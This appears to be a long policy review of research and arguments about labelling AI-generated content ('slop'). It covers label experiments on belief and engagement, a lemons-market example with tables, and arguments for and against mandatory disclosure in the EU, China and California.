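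Carney and colleagues' explanation would account for some of this. When a fake news picture comes from an unfamiliar account, viewers have no bond with its creator for a label to weaken. The wording of the label may matter too. In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no label on 760 people using simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Ambiguous labels made people uncomfortable, and they tended to avoid the content.

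*The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) studied another large video platform. It compared categories with many AI videos against categories with few, before and after the platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes of AI videos fell, but labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform had added the label. Li and colleagues suggest that disclosure eases distrust. Another possible explanation is that creators who follow labelling rules make better videos, and the researchers leave this kind of problem to future work. Comparing labelled with unlabelled AI videos also differs from the comparison on TikTok. A video can lose viewers by carrying a label and still do better than an unlabelled video that viewers suspect of being AI.

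The penalty for disclosing AI also depends on how human the content looks. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers on AI-generated influencers, invented characters who promote products on social media. Disclosing that the character was AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, and the drop was largest for highly realistic characters. A separate online experiment suggested that people felt let down because they had expected a human. But among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, realistic characters with a disclosure drew more engagement than less human-looking ones. If this holds elsewhere, the penalty may shrink as audiences get used to AI content.

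### Trust in the creator

Disclosing AI use can also make people trust a creator less. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), which found that people trusted someone less once that person disclosed using AI. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so any credit people gave for volunteering the information seems not to have been enough to prevent the loss.

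The penalty seems to depend on what else people think they are looking at. Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, and told some participants that AI had written them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), trust fell only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. Social media feeds contain the same kind of mixture. A label may harm a creator's standing less on a service where everyone expects AI, or where almost every post carries the same label.

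Giving a reason for using AI can soften the reaction. Li and Lu, whose work LeeYouk and Karahalios also review, found that people responded better to a news organisation that said it used generated images to protect someone's privacy than to one that said it did so to save money. People trusted both less than organisations that used photographs. In another study, detailed disclosures in news led more people to check sources but lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred the detail.

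LeeYouk and Karahalios built a system in which creators mark the parts of an image that AI made and explain why they used it. Fifteen viewers each judged nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The viewers used the explanations to assess the posts, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust what the image showed. That seems reasonable, since a creator can honestly explain how they made an image of something that never happened.

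### Belief and persuasion

Early research on how labels affect belief dealt with text. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the whole article with no human supervision, not that the headline was false. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) builds on these findings.

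In *Understanding AI transparency*, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) reviewed the research for an expert group advising the EU's AI Office and concluded that generic labels still often lead people to assume that AI made all of the content. That assumption would be right about most slop but wrong about an article that a journalist wrote and AI tidied up.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on images by showing each participant a single post and later asking how much they believed its main claim. In the first experiment, in October 2023, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The difference between "AI-generated" and "False" was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, in December 2023, a label saying that the image was made with AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD. Every label reduced belief, but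 those that warned of deception tended to reduce it more.

Pawelczyk and colleagues did not find that difference between wordings. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had taken place. The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations and the "Misleading" label by 0.28. The effects may be similar partly because the text under both labels said that AI had generated the media.

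The plain AI label also had about twice the effect it had in the American experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that the later date, the country or the presence of real photographs could explain the difference. The explanation about real photographs fits the Airbnb result. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed participants labelled and unlabelled pictures together, while each participant in the American experiment saw only one post and had nothing to compare it with.

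Neither study could show whether labels help people judge what is true, because neither put true claims next to labelled AI pictures. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) included such pairings in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each person saw 24 news-like posts, which paired true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images in equal numbers. When a false claim came with an AI image, people correctly rejected it 84.9 percent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 percent if it didn't.

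Despite that small gain, people also became less willing to believe true claims with labelled AI images, and their overall ability to tell true from false got slightly worse. On a scale where zero means guessing, it averaged 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that people took the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a similar result from two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on political news posts lowered people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

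Labels change belief in a picture more easily than they change opinions about policy. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92 percent of the people who saw one believed it.

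*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar pattern for text. The label made the text seem less accurate and made people less interested in the policy, but it did not significantly change their support for it. The results were much the same for one-sided and balanced texts. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on perceived accuracy either. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Li and Yang also found that labels had no significant effect on the perceived accuracy or credibility of text, or on people's intention to share it.

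Labels probably affect photographs and arguments differently because people use them differently. A photograph is evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value if AI made it. An argument for paying student athletes is no better or worse because AI wrote it, so a labelled AI article can still change readers' minds, however sceptical they say they are.

Even visual fakes may continue to influence people who know they are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had received a warning. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite this study among those that question how well labels work.

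### Posts without a label

A label may also change how people see the posts around it, as Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. If some false headlines carry a warning, readers may assume that the others have passed a check. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, warnings lowered belief in flagged headlines by 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised belief in unflagged ones by 0.011, about a third as much. In a second experiment, more noticeable warnings increased both effects but kept roughly the same ratio between them. Adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the effect on unflagged headlines, since a missing warning no longer implied approval. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* notes that explaining the labelling policy to participants does not remove the effect on unflagged headlines.

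The equivalent for AI labels is implied authenticity, the tendency to take unlabelled content as real because other content carries labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it in a German experiment by labelling only three of the six AI images that each participant saw. Perceived authenticity of the unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI labels were present, people were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made photographs.

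Altay and Gilardi, however, found no such spillover with headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues think that pictures may work differently from text, but they also found no rise in belief in true claims with human-made photographs. In the German experiment, the rise was statistically significant for real photographs. For unlabelled AI images, it was about half as large and not significant. The study was too small to establish whether the two rises differ. If they do, part of the effect is harmless or even useful, because people were right to believe the real photographs.

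For slop, the effect of labels on unlabelled AI images matters because labelling only some AI images could increase total belief in them. The label lowered an AI image's authenticity rating by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, while seeing labels raised the rating of unlabelled pictures by an average of 0.019. Roughly, if these effects held across a whole feed and all pictures got equal attention, labelling would increase total belief in AI images whenever fewer than about 17 percent of them had a label. Using the lower estimate for unlabelled AI images, 0.011, the threshold is about 11 percent. The true threshold may well be lower, since a quarter of the posts in the experiment carried labels and the spillover would probably weaken as labels became rarer.

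Labelling only some false pictures is therefore more likely to do net good than net harm, unless very few are labelled. But some fakes do more harm than others when people believe them. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that even a small rise in belief could matter when it applies to a lot of unlabelled misinformation. Someone who deliberately avoids the label would also benefit from other people's honest labelling.

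### Labels on slop

Few of these experiments used anything like Shrimp Jesus. Wittenberg and colleagues took their images from cases that journalists and fact-checkers had investigated. Pawelczyk and colleagues used mainly political posts, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues chose only realistic images for their AI posts. The TikTok data must contain plenty of slop, but the published effect is an average over all kinds of posts. We therefore have to infer the effect of labels on slop from studies of other material, and that effect probably varies with the type of slop.

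Labels probably hurt the appeal of openly artificial slop the least, because most people who see an image of Jesus as a crustacean already know it is AI-generated. Helberger and colleagues report that labels do not significantly reduce people's enjoyment of light entertainment such as funny videos, and Science Says cautions that the engagement penalty might not apply to accounts where people expect AI.

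Sentimental slop, by contrast, can win admiration for what viewers take to be a person's effort, as when Facebook users congratulated an AI-generated child on a painting. Experiments on TikTok creators and on emotional Instagram posts both suggest that a label damages this response most, so the makers of sentimental slop would have the strongest reason to leave the label off.

The AI kitchen with 40 million views falls somewhere in between. A label would probably make viewers doubt that the kitchen existed, but they had no creator to feel close to, and Wittenberg and colleagues found that people can stop believing a picture and still be about as willing to share it. A label might correct the false belief without reducing the number of AI kitchens in people's feeds.

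The experiments also provide little evidence about the burden that slop places on people. Researchers have asked participants whether they believe a post, like it or trust its creator, but seldom whether a label saves them time. Gong and colleagues came closest by measuring avoidance, but it came from people's discomfort with unclear labels, so it is poor evidence that labels help people choose what to skip.

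### What people want from labels

People may like AI labels more than the measured benefits justify. Of the participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey who had seen labels, 75.7 percent wanted them on real platforms and 13.5 percent did not. Before the survey, the researchers held five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU. Many thought labels would help them tell real images from generated ones, and some worried about older relatives who might be easier to fool. Half said they would think less of a labelled image.

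The focus groups struggled to agree on which images needed a label. One participant did not care about labels on pictures of dogs, pies or cars but wanted them on images of politicians and world events. Others pointed out that harmless-looking images could upset some people, and most participants eventually decided that all AI-generated images should be labelled, which is closer to China's rule than to the EU's. They found it harder to decide about edited photographs. A few thought that a filter or a tidied background needed no label, while some wanted a separate notice such as "edited with AI". Helberger and colleagues similarly recommend labels that tell people how AI was used, and ways for people to filter AI content or opt out of it.

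Most focus group participants doubted that users would be honest, and they rated self-disclosure the least reliable way to label. They liked metadata best, though some were surprised at how easily people can remove it. The participants were fairly comfortable with technology, so the wider public may know even less about how labels work.

Many people also doubt the labels they see. In one group in the survey, every AI image had a label and no human-made image did. Even so, 67.3 percent of that group said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 48.9 percent thought some human-made images were wrongly labelled as AI. The question may have prompted some of these answers by suggesting that there were mistakes. When the researchers asked which mistake was worse, 47.5 percent said both were equally bad, 33.6 percent chose the missing label and 17.4 percent chose the false one.

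## What are the arguments for requiring disclosure?

Most people who have seen AI labels want platforms to use them, but that alone does not justify forcing anyone to label their work. Supporters of compulsory disclosure make five main arguments, about deception, attention, the market for careful work, fairness to human creators and the need for records. These arguments would justify labels on different kinds of content.

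### Deception

The EU's rule on deepfakes assumes that silence can deceive. Bonk (2026), in *EU Will Mandate Labels On Authentic-Looking AI Content Starting August 2*, quotes a defence of the rule as a matter of "democracy protection" as well as customer protection. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Unless something tells them otherwise, people assume that a person made what they are looking at, or that a camera recorded it.
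2. This assumption affects what they believe, buy and admire.
3. A maker who says nothing benefits from a false belief that a few words would correct.

Therefore makers should have to say when they used AI.

Niel Bornman of the advertising group Publicis says in Birchall's *Businesses are declaring war on AI slop* (2026) that many people, especially younger ones, now assume everything they see online is fake. But general suspicion doesn't help anyone judge a particular picture. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether humans had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median score was 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People did worse with pictures they loved, calling their own favourite human-made 76.6 percent of the time, while other people said this of the same pictures only 54.6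 percent of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

The participants knew they were taking a test, and the pictures were probably better than most slop because they came from AI art enthusiasts. People may assume more often that a human made a picture when they see it in an ordinary feed, where nobody asks them who made it. The test also can't show whether people liked a picture because they thought a human had made it, or thought a human had made it because they liked it.

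Jacob Noti-Victor, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argues in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that people have preferences about how things are made as well as about the things themselves. This is his reply to the objection that someone who enjoyed a picture has lost nothing if AI made it. Few viewers gave much thought to the opening credits of Marvel's series *Secret Invasion* until its director said that AI had generated the images. Many people then called the choice unethical or lazy. Shoppers who buy free-range eggs have a similar preference, even if the eggs taste the same as any others.

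The law has never required authors to disclose a ghostwriter, which raises the question of why AI should be different. Noti-Victor argues that art lets people encounter another human mind, and that it loses this social value if they can't know whether a human made it. Ghostwritten work still comes from a human. The argument works well for novels and songs, which people often value as somebody's expression, but less well for a stock photograph of a kitchen, whose photographer viewers rarely think about. Noti-Victor also limits the argument to works where AI did the creative part, so a novelist who used AI to fix commas would have nothing to disclose.

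Makers may not think their silence exploits anyone. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a clear gap between what readers expect writers to disclose and what writers do disclose. Silence is deceptive only if the audience would reasonably expect to be told, which argues against a blanket disclosure rule. According to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026), one of Noti-Victor's own proposals would instead have the US Federal Trade Commission pursue only omissions that materially mislead consumers.

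The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned in The Atlantic against "counterfeit people", AI that passes for human. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reports that he wanted "horrific penalties" for disabling watermarks. His concern would cover an invented influencer who chats with fans, but not an AI-generated video of whales falling from the sky.

The deception argument hardly applies to openly artificial slop, because viewers already know that AI made it. TechnoLlama's *Doctor Strangellama*, a post on a technology law blog, cites IngaRose, an AI-generated singer that topped the iTunes charts although its Instagram profile was fairly open about using AI. The post supports some transparency rules, but argues that a label is likely to matter only where someone is deceived about authenticity and is unlikely to solve the problem of volume.

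Renée DiResta, one of the researchers who studied Shrimp Jesus, argues in the report by Weedon and colleagues that even openly artificial slop is a danger, because large amounts of cartoonish AI content get people used to synthetic pictures and so provide cover for manipulation. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, altered to make her look tearful and to darken her skin. Officials dismissed it as a meme. But labels on the cartoons would not have told anyone that this photograph was altered, and might even have made it look more genuine because it had no label. The argument for labelling the photograph is the ordinary one, that it could deceive people.

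### Attention

Weedon and colleagues compare slop to spam, which is cheap to produce and expensive to filter. The argument from attention treats this imbalance as a reason for labels:

1. Slop costs its maker very little, but it costs other people time to recognise and sort.
2. People who impose costs on others should bear some of those costs.
3. Makers already know whether they used AI, so they can supply this information far more cheaply than viewers can work it out.

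Therefore makers should label AI content.

Jo Jo Funland, a YouTube channel aimed at children, has published up to 50 AI-generated videos in a day. If 10,000 parents each spend five seconds working out whether one of these videos is AI-generated, they spend almost 14 hours in total. The video's maker could have disclosed it in a few seconds by ticking a box.

By the time a parent reads a label on the screen, the video has already interrupted them. A label saves much more time if software can act on it before anyone sees the post. Pinterest has introduced tools for filtering out AI content, and TikTok has considered letting users choose how much of it they see, though not block it completely. Li and Banks point out that recommendation algorithms currently treat every like as a request for more, so users have to do the sorting. If AI videos carried reliable labels, a platform could distinguish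 a taste for cat videos from a taste for AI cat videos.

A filter based on AI origin removes good AI work and leaves clickbait made by people in place, but this matters less if the filter is optional. Someone who would rather miss a few good AI pictures than scroll past hundreds of bad ones can turn it on.

However, some recipients can't safely filter out AI-generated content. Willison quotes a software maintainer on people who notice a real fault, then have an AI tool rewrite their report. The rewritten report is full of confident, often wrong guesses about the cause, which obscure what the person saw. The maintainer can't discard the report without losing that observation, and an AI label wouldn't make it easier to read. Requiring people to describe the fault in their own words would help more.

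The argument that disclosure saves attention may also weaken as AI improves. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators* (2026) summarises an economic model of a content market by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu. In the model, mediocre AI content clogs recommendations and harms both consumers and professional creators, but both can gain once AI content is good enough. The researchers recommend that platforms label AI content, and Zou says the problem would disappear if consumers could clearly identify professional work. But Zou also advises professionals to use AI themselves, and a plain AI label would then put their work in the same category as slop.

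### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how bad products can drive out good ones. A "lemon" is a car with hidden faults. Sellers know which cars are lemons and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell. The average car gets worse, the price falls again and more owners withdraw. *AI-generated lemons* applies the idea to AI text in scientific journals and on social media, and the designer Frank Chimero applies it to search results and social feeds. For slop, the argument is:

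1. Buyers can't tell careful work from slop before they pay for it.
2. They therefore pay the same for both, according to the average quality.
3. Careful work costs more to make, so its makers leave when the price no longer covers their costs.
4. A label would let buyers tell the difference.

Therefore AI-made work should carry a label.

Suppose a careful gardening guide is worth $10 to a reader and a slop guide is worth $2. A hundred careful authors each sell one guide. Half need at least $7 a copy to keep writing, and the other half need at least $5. Then a hundred slop guides appear that look just as good in the shop, and their makers will accept any price.

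| Stage | Careful guides | Slop guides | What a reader will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slop arrives | 100 | 0 | $10.00 |
| The slop arrives | 100 | 100 | $6.00 |
| Authors who need $7 leave | 50 | 100 | $4.67 |
| Authors who need $5 leave | 0 | 100 | $2.00 |

Readers lose as well as authors. They would have paid $10 for guides whose authors needed only $5 or $7, and now they can't buy them.

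A truthful label reading "slop" would fix this market at once, since careful guides would sell for $10 again. But readers would learn less from a label reading "AI". Suppose AI wrote 80 of the 100 slop guides and people wrote the other 20 without it, while 20 of the careful authors drafted their guides with AI, then checked and rewrote them. If everyone labels honestly, the unlabelled guides are 80 careful ones and 20 bad ones, worth $8.40 on average, so their careful authors stay. The labelled guides are 20 careful ones and 80 bad ones, worth $3.60 on average, so the 20 careful authors who used AI leave.

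If the label applies only to AI guides that nobody has checked, the 20 careful authors no longer need one, unlabelled guides are worth $8.67 on average, and all 100 careful authors stay. For this purpose, the useful information is that nobody checked the work, and the AI Act comes close to a label of this kind by exempting reviewed text.

Most of the slop also has to be labelled. With the plain AI label, if more than 28 of the 80 AI slop guides went unlabelled, the average value of the unlabelled guides would fall below $7 and the authors who need that much would leave. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experiment with a simulated market for AI systems, similarly concluded that even a simple badge could reduce harmful choices if it reliably flagged the bad systems.

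Buyers must also see the label before they pay. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated content but doesn't tell customers about it. Amazon's definition covers text that an AI tool created even if the author edited it heavily, so the 20 careful authors in the example would have to declare it.

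Real book markets only partly resemble Akerlof's. Readers have trouble judging a book in advance. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether it contained AI text. Ratings can also mislead. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews complained of AI authorship.

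Earnings from human work have fallen, as the argument predicts. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured each novel's revenue up to 90 days after release. Among novels with no detected AI text, 2025 releases earned less per selling book than 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. But readers seem able to distinguish AI writing from human writing to some extent. Novels that the detector classed as more than a quarter AI text made up 20 percent of the titles but earned 11.3 percent of the revenue.

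Careful authors don't seem to be leaving, however. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before language models arrived have released more books since 2023, and that the number of human-written books has held steady. They estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025. Most AI books attract few readers, but so many come out that some are worth reading. A defender of the lemons argument could reply that established authors can rely on their reputations, since Akerlof counted brand names among the remedies, but that a careful first-time novelist can't. That may be a reason to worry about the future, but it doesn't show that the market for books is collapsing now.

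### Fairness to human creators

Many creators are paid from a shared pool of subscription or advertising money. If AI content takes part of the pool, less is left for everyone else, even though its makers have spent a fraction of the time or money on their work. Subscribers who want their money to pay for human work can't insist on it unless they know what AI made. On this argument, makers paid from the pool should disclose their use of AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, wants rules requiring authors, publishers and shops to label AI-generated works.

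Suppose a reading service divides $1 million a month among 100 million pages read, which is one cent a page. If AI books add another 25 million pages read but no new subscribers, the rate drops to 0.8 cents. An author whose books are read as much as before then earns a fifth less.

Something like this may be happening on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service for ebooks. Novels without AI text earn a larger share of revenue than novels with a lot of it, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found that this lead was 8.4 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available on the service. This fits the fairness argument but doesn't prove it, since those genres may differ in other ways. On YouTube, the French Whisperer, a history creator, reported about a 60 percent drop in views over a year and blamed AI slop. In music, *Dream machine* (2026) cites a report that 56.9 percent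 of new independent songs released in China were AI-generated. That figure counts releases rather than plays, and songs that nobody plays take little or nothing from a pool divided by listening.

Cheaper competition isn't necessarily unfair. Shane Culloty notes in a contribution to Weedon and colleagues' report that music software has long produced realistic drum parts that save the cost of a session drummer. One reply is that competition is fair only when audiences know what they are choosing, but this depends on the deception argument, and it gives human musicians no grounds to object to an openly artificial singer whom listeners prefer.

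A label also doesn't change who gets paid. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) calls the platforms' payments "source-blind" because they reward views and clicks regardless of how the content was made. YouTube says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or its eligibility for payment, and Spotify says it doesn't rank music lower when its makers responsibly disclose their use of AI.

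Evidence from a large marketplace for stock images suggests that labels don't prevent displacement either. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam found that generative AI sharply reduced the output of non-AI images there, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. The Advertising Research Foundation's *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025) notes that the marketplace labelled AI images. Some buyers evidently wanted cheap pictures and didn't mind whether AI had made them.

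Supporters can answer that a platform has to know what AI made before it can pay for it differently. Dan Conway, who heads Britain's Publishers Association, told Birchall that slop would lose its appeal if nobody could make money from it. But a platform may be able to cut off the money without knowing what AI made. In the mathematical model of *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), a platform that pays creators only above a minimum threshold does about as well as one with an AI detector. The model assumes that every creator can use AI equally well, so it leaves out creators who work only by hand, the people the fairness argument is about. In practice, a payment threshold could also hurt a careful beginner with a small audience.

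A platform that wanted separate payment rates could base them on a confidential declaration. Amazon already collects the information it would need for this, so paying fairly doesn't require a public label.

### Records

One argument for requiring disclosure is that it creates records for people who may never look at the content. Researchers need to know what AI made to measure how much there is and what it does. Companies that develop AI models need to know because training on AI output can damage their models. Software often can't work out the origin of a text or picture afterwards, but the tool that made it can record this with almost no effort. So providers should mark AI content when their tools produce it.

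Without reliable records of which books contain AI text, researchers struggle to measure how common it is. Reimers and Waldfogel found signs of AI in more than half of the books released in 2025, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found some AI text in 37 percent of the novels they examined. The two teams studied different kinds of books over different periods, and without those records nobody can say how much of the gap comes from their detectors. Dibia found that 35.1 percent of critical reviews of books about generative AI accused the book of being AI-written, compared with less than 6 percent in every other category. Readers may have noticed real AI text, or the subject may have made them suspicious. Dibia could not tell which, because the accuracy of detectors depends on how the text was produced.

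The worry about training comes from a 2024 paper in Nature, in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on AI output causes irreversible defects, because rare kinds of content disappear. If AI pictures of dogs show mostly golden retrievers, for instance, a model trained on them might produce even fewer rare breeds. But developers can avoid indiscriminate training by selecting and cleaning their data. Weedon and colleagues, who discuss the paper, accept that the size of the problem outside the laboratory is contested.

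If honest makers are the only ones who label their content, the records will miss much of the slop, and researchers may wrongly conclude that there is little of it. Marks that the AI tool adds itself avoid part of this problem. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) explains that Anthropic marks the text its newer models write by adjusting how they select words and word fragments, and adds source information to images. The article objects that marking does not solve the core problem, especially in scholarship. That objection is fair if the aim is to improve the quality of papers, but counting AI content and keeping it out of training data require only that software can recognise it.

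### How much content each argument covers

Only the argument from records supports marking all AI content, however unrealistic or well made, and a machine-readable mark is enough for that purpose. Filters also work best when every AI post is marked, because they miss posts they can't identify, and they could use the same hidden marks.

The deception argument supports visible labels on realistic pictures, sound and video. If Noti-Victor is right, it also supports labelling novels and songs that people assume were made by humans, and online personalities they assume are human, even when no realistic images are involved. It doesn't support labelling obviously unreal content, such as a video of a talking strawberry.

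The arguments about attention, the market for lemons and fairness mainly support rules for mass-produced content. Somebody who makes one AI birthday card for a friend wastes almost nobody's time, drives no careful author out of business and takes no money from a shared pool. The lemons argument also wouldn't justify labelling AI-assisted work that a person has checked, and the fairness argument applies only to content that earns money. None of the labelling laws in the EU, China or California singles out mass production.

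## What are the arguments against requiring disclosure?

Labelling rules cover far more than mass-produced content, so they also affect satirists, careful authors and people who use AI only to fix their grammar. Much of the opposition is on their behalf. Some critics object to all AI labels, even voluntary ones, while others object only to labels that governments require.

### The wrong target

The head of growth at Substack, a newsletter platform, makes a personal case against labels in *Hey-hey! Ho-ho! The AI slop has got to go!* (2026). The essay imagines two students writing the same research paper in 1996, 2011 and 2026. The good student checks sources in a library, then on Google, then in the output of an AI tool. The lazy one invents statistics, later copies Wikipedia and finally hands in whatever a chatbot produces. Each time, the papers differ because of the students' effort, and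 the tool makes no difference. As an argument against disclosure, this becomes:

1. Readers want work that is accurate and worth their time.
2. Careful and careless people use the same AI tools.
3. An AI label therefore doesn't help readers tell good work from bad.

Therefore nobody should have to provide one.

Labels may mislead readers about quality. Helberger and colleagues report that labels on news and political content tend to make people think less of it, however good it is.

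But AI labels can be informative even if careful and careless people both use AI, as long as careless people use it more. In the lemons example, half of the 200 gardening guides are slop. AI wrote 80 of the 100 slop guides and helped with 20 of the 100 careful ones. So a reader who learns that AI was involved in a guide should raise their estimate of the chance that it is slop from 50 to 80 percent. Reading the label is also much faster than testing the guide's advice, which could take a whole growing season.

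This reply depends on who uses AI. If all 100 careful authors began drafting with AI, only 44 percent of the labelled guides would be slop, while all 20 unlabelled guides would be. The label would then steer readers towards the worst books. Amazon's readers spend less on novels full of AI text than the number of such novels would suggest, so AI use is probably still a sign of lower quality there, though it may become a weaker one each year.

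Some readers also care about how a text was made. According to Daily Maverick (2026), Substack's official position is that the problem is passing off AI writing as a person's. The company has added a scanner for AI text and a "How I make this" statement for writers. Its head of growth argues, however, that a thought can be wholly the writer's own even if AI supplied the words. The same executive accepts that using AI to hide having nothing to say is deceitful, and that criticism applies to much slop text.

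The argument that people can judge content without knowing how it was produced is weakest for realistic pictures, because whether a photograph is accurate depends largely on how it was made.

### No clear line

Anja Bechmann, one of the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice, told Aarhus University that using AI for all or part of a piece of content has almost become the norm, which makes it hard to design one labelling model for every setting. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (2026) cites an industry estimate that up to 74 percent of new web pages contain some AI-generated content. The objection runs:

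1. Most work will soon involve some AI.
2. If all of it carried a label, people would learn little from the label and stop noticing it.
3. A rule therefore needs a threshold somewhere between correcting spelling and generating a whole work.
4. Any threshold will treat very similar pieces of work differently, and makers often won't know which side they are on.

Therefore lawmakers should not require labels.

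Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* argues that people get used to constant warnings, so they may scroll past the label on a fake video during an election, when it matters most.

Four cases show how much depends on the choice of threshold:

| Case | Did AI touch it? | Did AI choose most of the words? | Did AI supply the substance? | Did it go out unchecked? |
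|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse writes an article and has AI correct the spelling | Yes | No | No | No |
| An engineer writes a report in Polish, has AI translate it into English and checks the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A gardener gives AI a page of notes, then checks and partly rewrites the article it produces | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| A website owner types in a title and posts the AI article unread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

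A rule based on whether AI touched the work would make the nurse add a label. One based on who chose the words, which is roughly how Amazon defines AI-generated books, would treat the engineer like the website owner. A rule based on where the substance came from would leave the gardener guessing how much of the article came from the notes. A rule based on whether someone checked the work would clearly separate the website owner from the other three, but only the maker can be sure whether the checking happened. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) also points out that the EU's exemption for reviewed text assumes that review is enough, and that readers may disagree.

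One way to avoid the problem is a graded label, such as the REAL Rating, a five-point scale modelled on the levels of automation in cars. It would let the nurse and the website owner give different answers, but it replaces one disputed boundary with four. Mistakes would be smaller, though, because choosing a level one step too high or too low misleads people less than a wrong yes or no.

Pictures need a different test, because checking a fake photograph doesn't make it real. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, suggests asking whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. She counts beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline. Using AI to extend the edge of a holiday photograph might add more sand, which wouldn't change what people conclude from the picture, but the same tool could make a protest look larger by adding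 200 demonstrators.

A policy expert quoted in *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of how organisations govern synthetic media, thinks the question "synthetic or not" creates "a false binary" and distracts people from asking whether to trust the content. Others in the study wanted context attached to all media, including media made without AI, which would be a much larger task than labelling AI slop.

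The best reply to this objection is that a blurred boundary is a problem only for cases near it. The website owner meets every test in the table, and most text that people call slop resembles their article. Lawmakers could exempt the nurse, the engineer and perhaps the gardener, and still require the website owner to label an article that nobody read.

Technical marks don't follow these distinctions, however. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a hand-drafted press release could pick up the word pattern Anthropic uses as a watermark when Claude only cleans it up or translates it. The copyright research centre CREATe notes that the EU's exemption for standard editing doesn't forbid companies from marking such text. According to The Next Web (2026), a detector can find the pattern across 500 or 1,000 words, so a short proofread email would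 be hard to identify. Claude would have chosen almost every English word in the engineer's report, and a detector probably couldn't tell it from the website owner's article.

### The burden on honest makers

Labels cost creators trust and engagement, and the next objection concerns who pays:

1. Audiences think less of work when they learn that AI was involved.
2. Careful makers follow disclosure rules, and many slop producers don't.
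3. Disclosure rules therefore penalise careful makers and leave slop producers untouched, or even help them if people take unlabelled posts for real.

Therefore such rules do more harm than good.

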